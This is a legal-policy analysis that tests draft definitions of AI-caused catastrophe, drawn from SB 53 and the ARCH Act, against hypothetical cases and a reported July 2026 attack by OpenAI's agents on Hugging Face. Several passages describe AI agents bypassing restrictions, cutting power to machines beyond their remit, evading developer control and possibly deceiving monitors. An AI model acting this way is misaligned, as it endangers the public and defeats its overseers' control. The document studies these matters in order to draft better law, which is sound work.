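- **The behaviour definition** follows California's SB 53. *A frontier developer must pay a civil penalty, whether or not it was at fault, if its frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident by (a) giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder or assault if a human did it; or (c) evading the control of its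 developer or user.*
- **The total-harm definition** follows the ARCH Act. *A frontier developer must compensate the victims, whether or not it was at fault, if its models cause the death of at least 100 people, or serious injury to at least 500, in one event or over any twelve months.*

Two of these definitions differ from their source texts so that a court could apply them to the cases. The ecocide text has no figure of 100, and SB 53 imposes duties based on a risk rather than penalizing a result. The results below assume that frontier developers built every system in the cases on frontier models.

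| Case | Intent | Risk | Behaviour | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a man releases a pathogen, and 4,000 people die | No. He had no group in view | Yes for the man, probably not for the developer | Yes, if the help was "expert-level" | Probably, if the model "caused" the deaths |
| B: agents disable a grid, and 300 patients die | No. Nobody intended it | Only if a company knew of the danger | Probably, if this was a "cyberattack" | Probably |
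| C: slightly harmful advice kills 200 users a year | No. Nobody intended it | Only if the developer knew the rate and the benefits were small | No. There was no single incident | Yes, but proof could take ten years |
| D: an army picks members of an ethnic group for killing | Yes | Yes | No, if people properly checked each target | Not the army, but possibly its supplier |

No definition gives a plain "yes" in all four cases. The definitions also cover different defendants. In Case A, for example, the risk definition mainly covers the man who released the pathogen, while the behaviour definition covers only the developer whose model helped him.

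### Case A: the pathogen

The attacker falls outside the intent definition because he did not choose his victims for their membership of a group. If he had released the pathogen at a religious minority's main festival after writing that he wanted the minority gone, he would be guilty, provided the part of the group he meant to destroy was substantial. The model's help and the developer's precautions would be the same in both versions.

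The risk definition requires knowledge of a substantial likelihood, so a man who hopes to kill thousands but thinks his home-made pathogen will probably fail could fall outside it. To cover him, a drafter should write "intending to cause, or knowing of a substantial likelihood of causing". The developer's chief executive, whose tester put the chance of an epidemic at 5 per cent, would probably fall outside either wording.

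Under the behaviour definition, the dispute would be over the term "expert-level". SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, exempts public information, so a developer might avoid liability under a similar law if the logs showed that the model had only repeated a textbook chapter. If the model had instead looked at the man's failed experiments and told him how to correct each one, he could not have got the same help from a textbook.

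How the total-harm definition applies depends on the meaning of "cause". Courts sometimes hold that one person's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation from someone else's earlier conduct. The ARCH Act, published by the Future of Life Institute, stops developers from blaming the model but has no similar rule about crimes by users. A drafter who wants the developer to be liable in Case A should replace "cause" with "materially contribute to, even if another person's crime also contributed".

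### Case B: the power grid

Under the risk definition, liability in Case B depends on what each company knew. Suppose one company had watched its agents cut off test machines' power eleven times, and had then left the agents connected to a live grid that served hospitals. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew of a substantial likelihood of mass death. But the company's worst mistake was failing to disconnect the agents, which the definition may not cover because it mentions only developing, releasing and using a system.

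The Stop Ecocide Foundation's panel dealt with this problem in its commentary by reading "acts" to include omissions and the combined effect of several acts. Killean thinks this is not enough, because a court also needs to know what duty the accused had, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the accused could have prevented it. An AI statute could specify the duty by requiring anyone who runs agents to be able to stop them, and to do so on learning that they endanger life.

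The behaviour definition depends on the word "cyberattack", which SB 53 does not define and which may not cover agents with valid passwords. Such agents may not have evaded anyone's control either, since an agent with permission to balance the load on a grid could cut off a hospital while doing its assigned job. Adding "disabling a service that people need to live" to the list would cover these cases whether or not they count as cyberattacks.

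The total-harm definition fits the number of deaths, but the word "cause" raises another problem. Suppose three companies' agents took part, and the agents of any two companies would have been enough to bring down the grid. Each company could then show that the patients would have died even without its agents, and all three would escape liability if a court applied that test strictly. The phrase "materially contribute" solves this problem too.

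The ARCH Act also covers disrupted infrastructure, so the failed grid would qualify even if nobody had died, and the bill's usual cap on civil penalties of $5 million per violation would not apply.

### The near miss at Hugging Face

None of the four definitions clearly covers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because nobody is known to have died. That is defensible when a definition is used to impose a penalty, but the attack also led to no report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

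Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the wording one element at a time. California, New York and Illinois (in a law called SB 315) use the same four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. The remaining kind has three conditions:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That was arguable, since the agents had bypassed restrictions, but the public record in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
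- This must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. That was also arguable, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception.
- The incident must have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. This was the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

All three conditions must hold at once, so a developer with good reason to doubt any one of them can decline to report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the law gets the order wrong, because officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until they have the details a report would give them. Arnold and Llerena would let either deception or loss of control trigger a report, without requiring either one.

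OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company's proposed trigger was conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This trigger would be much easier to apply because it requires no deaths and no finding about what the model intended. The emergency services office defended the narrower law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. A drafter can address that concern by requiring a short first report, with fuller details only on request.

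### Case C: the harmful advice

Under the risk definition, the outcome of Case C depends on which benefits the court counts. If the court compares 200 deaths a year with everything the model does for 200 million people, the harm will rarely look "clearly excessive". But if the developer could correct the advice in a week for $2 million, the fair comparison is between 200 deaths and the $2 million saved by leaving the error in place. The definition should therefore count only benefits that the developer could not have obtained more safely.

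The total-harm definition covers Case C regardless of what the developer knew, but the claimants would probably need the developer's logs to prove enough deaths.

### Case D: the targeting system

The phrase "with the help of an AI system" allows the intent definition to cover the army case, in which the system only picks names and soldiers do the killing. If the draft had required the AI system itself to kill, it would have excluded this case, the only one of the four that the Genocide Convention already covers.

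The risk definition also covers the army's commanders, including an officer who knew what the lists were for but did not share the aim. A charge under it would be a poor substitute for a genocide charge because a conviction would not record why the army chose these victims.

Under the behaviour definition, the result depends on how carefully officers reviewed the lists. If an officer properly examined and approved every name, there was meaningful human oversight and the definition does not apply. If he approved each name in seconds, a court could decide that the oversight was not meaningful, but SB 53 contains no test for "meaningful". The defendant would be the developer that supplied the system, and its best defence would be that the army's officers had carefully chosen whom to kill. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" is sensible for describing agents that escape control, but harmful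 in a definition that must also cover deliberate killing. The single-incident rule could also exclude Case D if the army killed its victims a few at a time.

The total-harm definition could make the supplier pay compensation, but it applies only to frontier developers, not to armies that use their models. On its own, a compensation law of this kind would not apply to the people who planned the genocide.

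### The 10^26 threshold

The behaviour definition would cover none of the four cases if the models had taken slightly fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations could give the man in Case A the same help, and 4,000 people would still die, but its developer would owe no penalty.

Capable models below the threshold already exist. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) quoted a new Anthropic article in December 2026 as stating that the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the models Anthropic had released that year, so the largest could still be above the threshold. Even so, a definition with this threshold could exclude most of a leading developer's recent models.

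*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits. But it does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a legal threshold based on loss alone would miss abilities gained there.

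The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to judge the company instead, for example by its yearly spending on AI research or computing. Spending is easier to audit than a model's abilities, and a company knows its budget before it starts training. But this approach would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature accepted in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

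SB 53 already contains an alternative in its whistleblower chapter, which defines "catastrophic risk" by reference to any foundation model, with no minimum amount of computation for the model itself. A drafter could define harm the same way and use computation or spending only to decide which companies must publish frameworks and file reports. A small developer might then owe compensation it could never pay, so this approach works best with insurance or a common fund.

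### Over-reach test 1: a product defect that kills 120 people

A definition can also fail by covering too much. Suppose a boiler maker uses a general-purpose model to write an installation manual. The model gets one measurement for the exhaust pipe wrong, and nobody at the company checks it. Over one winter, carbon monoxide kills 120 people in separate homes.

The intent and behaviour definitions rightly exclude this case. So does the risk definition, as long as nobody knew of the danger. If the boiler maker learned of the error and kept selling boilers with the same manual, it might become guilty under the risk definition, which would be the right result.

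The total-harm definition wrongly covers the boiler manual case, because a frontier developer's model helped to cause at least 100 deaths within twelve months. The developer would have to pay for an error that a gas engineer at the boiler company could have found with a ruler. Product liability law already lets the families sue the boiler maker. Their claim against the model's developer is less certain, because courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. A companion proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would settle that question by applying ordinary product liability rules to AI, which suits a defective manual better than a law on catastrophes does.

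Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths would exclude the boilers, but also Cases B and C. A more precise fix would exclude "harm from a product that another business sold, if legislation required that business to check the product's safety before sale". Case C would still count, because its users followed the model's advice directly. The duty to check has to come from legislation, since a developer could otherwise escape the definition by writing the duty into every customer's contract.

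A single-purpose system, such as software that only controls a car's brakes, needs its own exception. The ARCH Act has one, but it contains a drafting error. It excludes single-task models from the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, whereas liability depends on the defined term "frontier AI model". A court would probably infer what the drafters meant, but using one term throughout would remove the doubt.

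### Over-reach test 2: a vaccination programme that saves 30,000 lives

Suppose a health ministry uses a general-purpose model to plan a vaccination campaign, including which of two vaccines each person should get. The campaign reaches 60 million people and prevents 30,000 deaths. Rare side effects kill two people per million, or 120 in all. The ministry expected these deaths and told the public about the risk.

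The intent definition does not apply, and the behaviour definition has no item that fits. The risk definition passes this test only because it weighs benefits. The ministry knew that about 120 people would die, but those deaths were not excessive compared with 30,000 lives saved. However, the definition covers conduct that is unlawful *or* wanton. If the planners had broken a data protection rule when they gave the model patients' records, their conduct would be unlawful, and a prosecutor could skip weighing the benefits.

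To fix this, the draft should replace "unlawfully" with "in breach of a law that protects life or health" and require an unjustified risk in every case. Killean recommends considering "unjustified risk" for ecocide as a less demanding test than "clearly excessive". For the vaccination programme, this test would also require a court to consider if the risk was justified, whether or not the planners had broken another law.

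The total-harm definition covers the programme if a court accepts that the model's choice of vaccines caused the deaths. Neither that definition nor the ARCH Act has an exception for beneficial uses. Subtracting the lives saved from the deaths would protect the ministry's supplier, but it would also excuse the developer in Case C for an error it could fix in a week, provided the model's other advice saved enough people. A better exception would exclude "known side effects of a treatment that a health authority approved and whose risks patients were told about". The people harmed should still receive compensation, for example through a no-fault programme like the one the United States has for injuries from certain vaccines.

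### Signs that a draft is failing

- **Nobody could prove the cases it covers.** For each test case, the drafter should write down what evidence would prove each element and who holds it. If the only evidence is in the developer's logs, the law needs a duty to keep them. If a condition can be checked only after an investigation, as with SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk", it should not decide whether an investigation starts.
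- **It covers ordinary commerce.** Replacing "AI system" with "product" is a quick test. If the draft would then make every large maker of cars, ladders or painkillers liable for a catastrophe, it needs an exception for harms that other laws already handle, or a requirement of unjustified risk.
- **It depends on technical terms that will date.** In its yearly review of SB 53's technical definitions, California's technology department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, how complex that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A term that does badly on all three belongs in a schedule that a regulator can amend. So does any number that engineers could get below without making a model less dangerous.
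- **Nobody can be named as the defendant.** The drafter should try to fill in the name of a person, company or government for each case. In Case B, the intent definition leaves that space empty, and the ARCH Act expressly forbids filling it with the name of the AI model. In Case D, the total-harm definition supplies the wrong name, because it may reach the company that built the system but not the army that used it.
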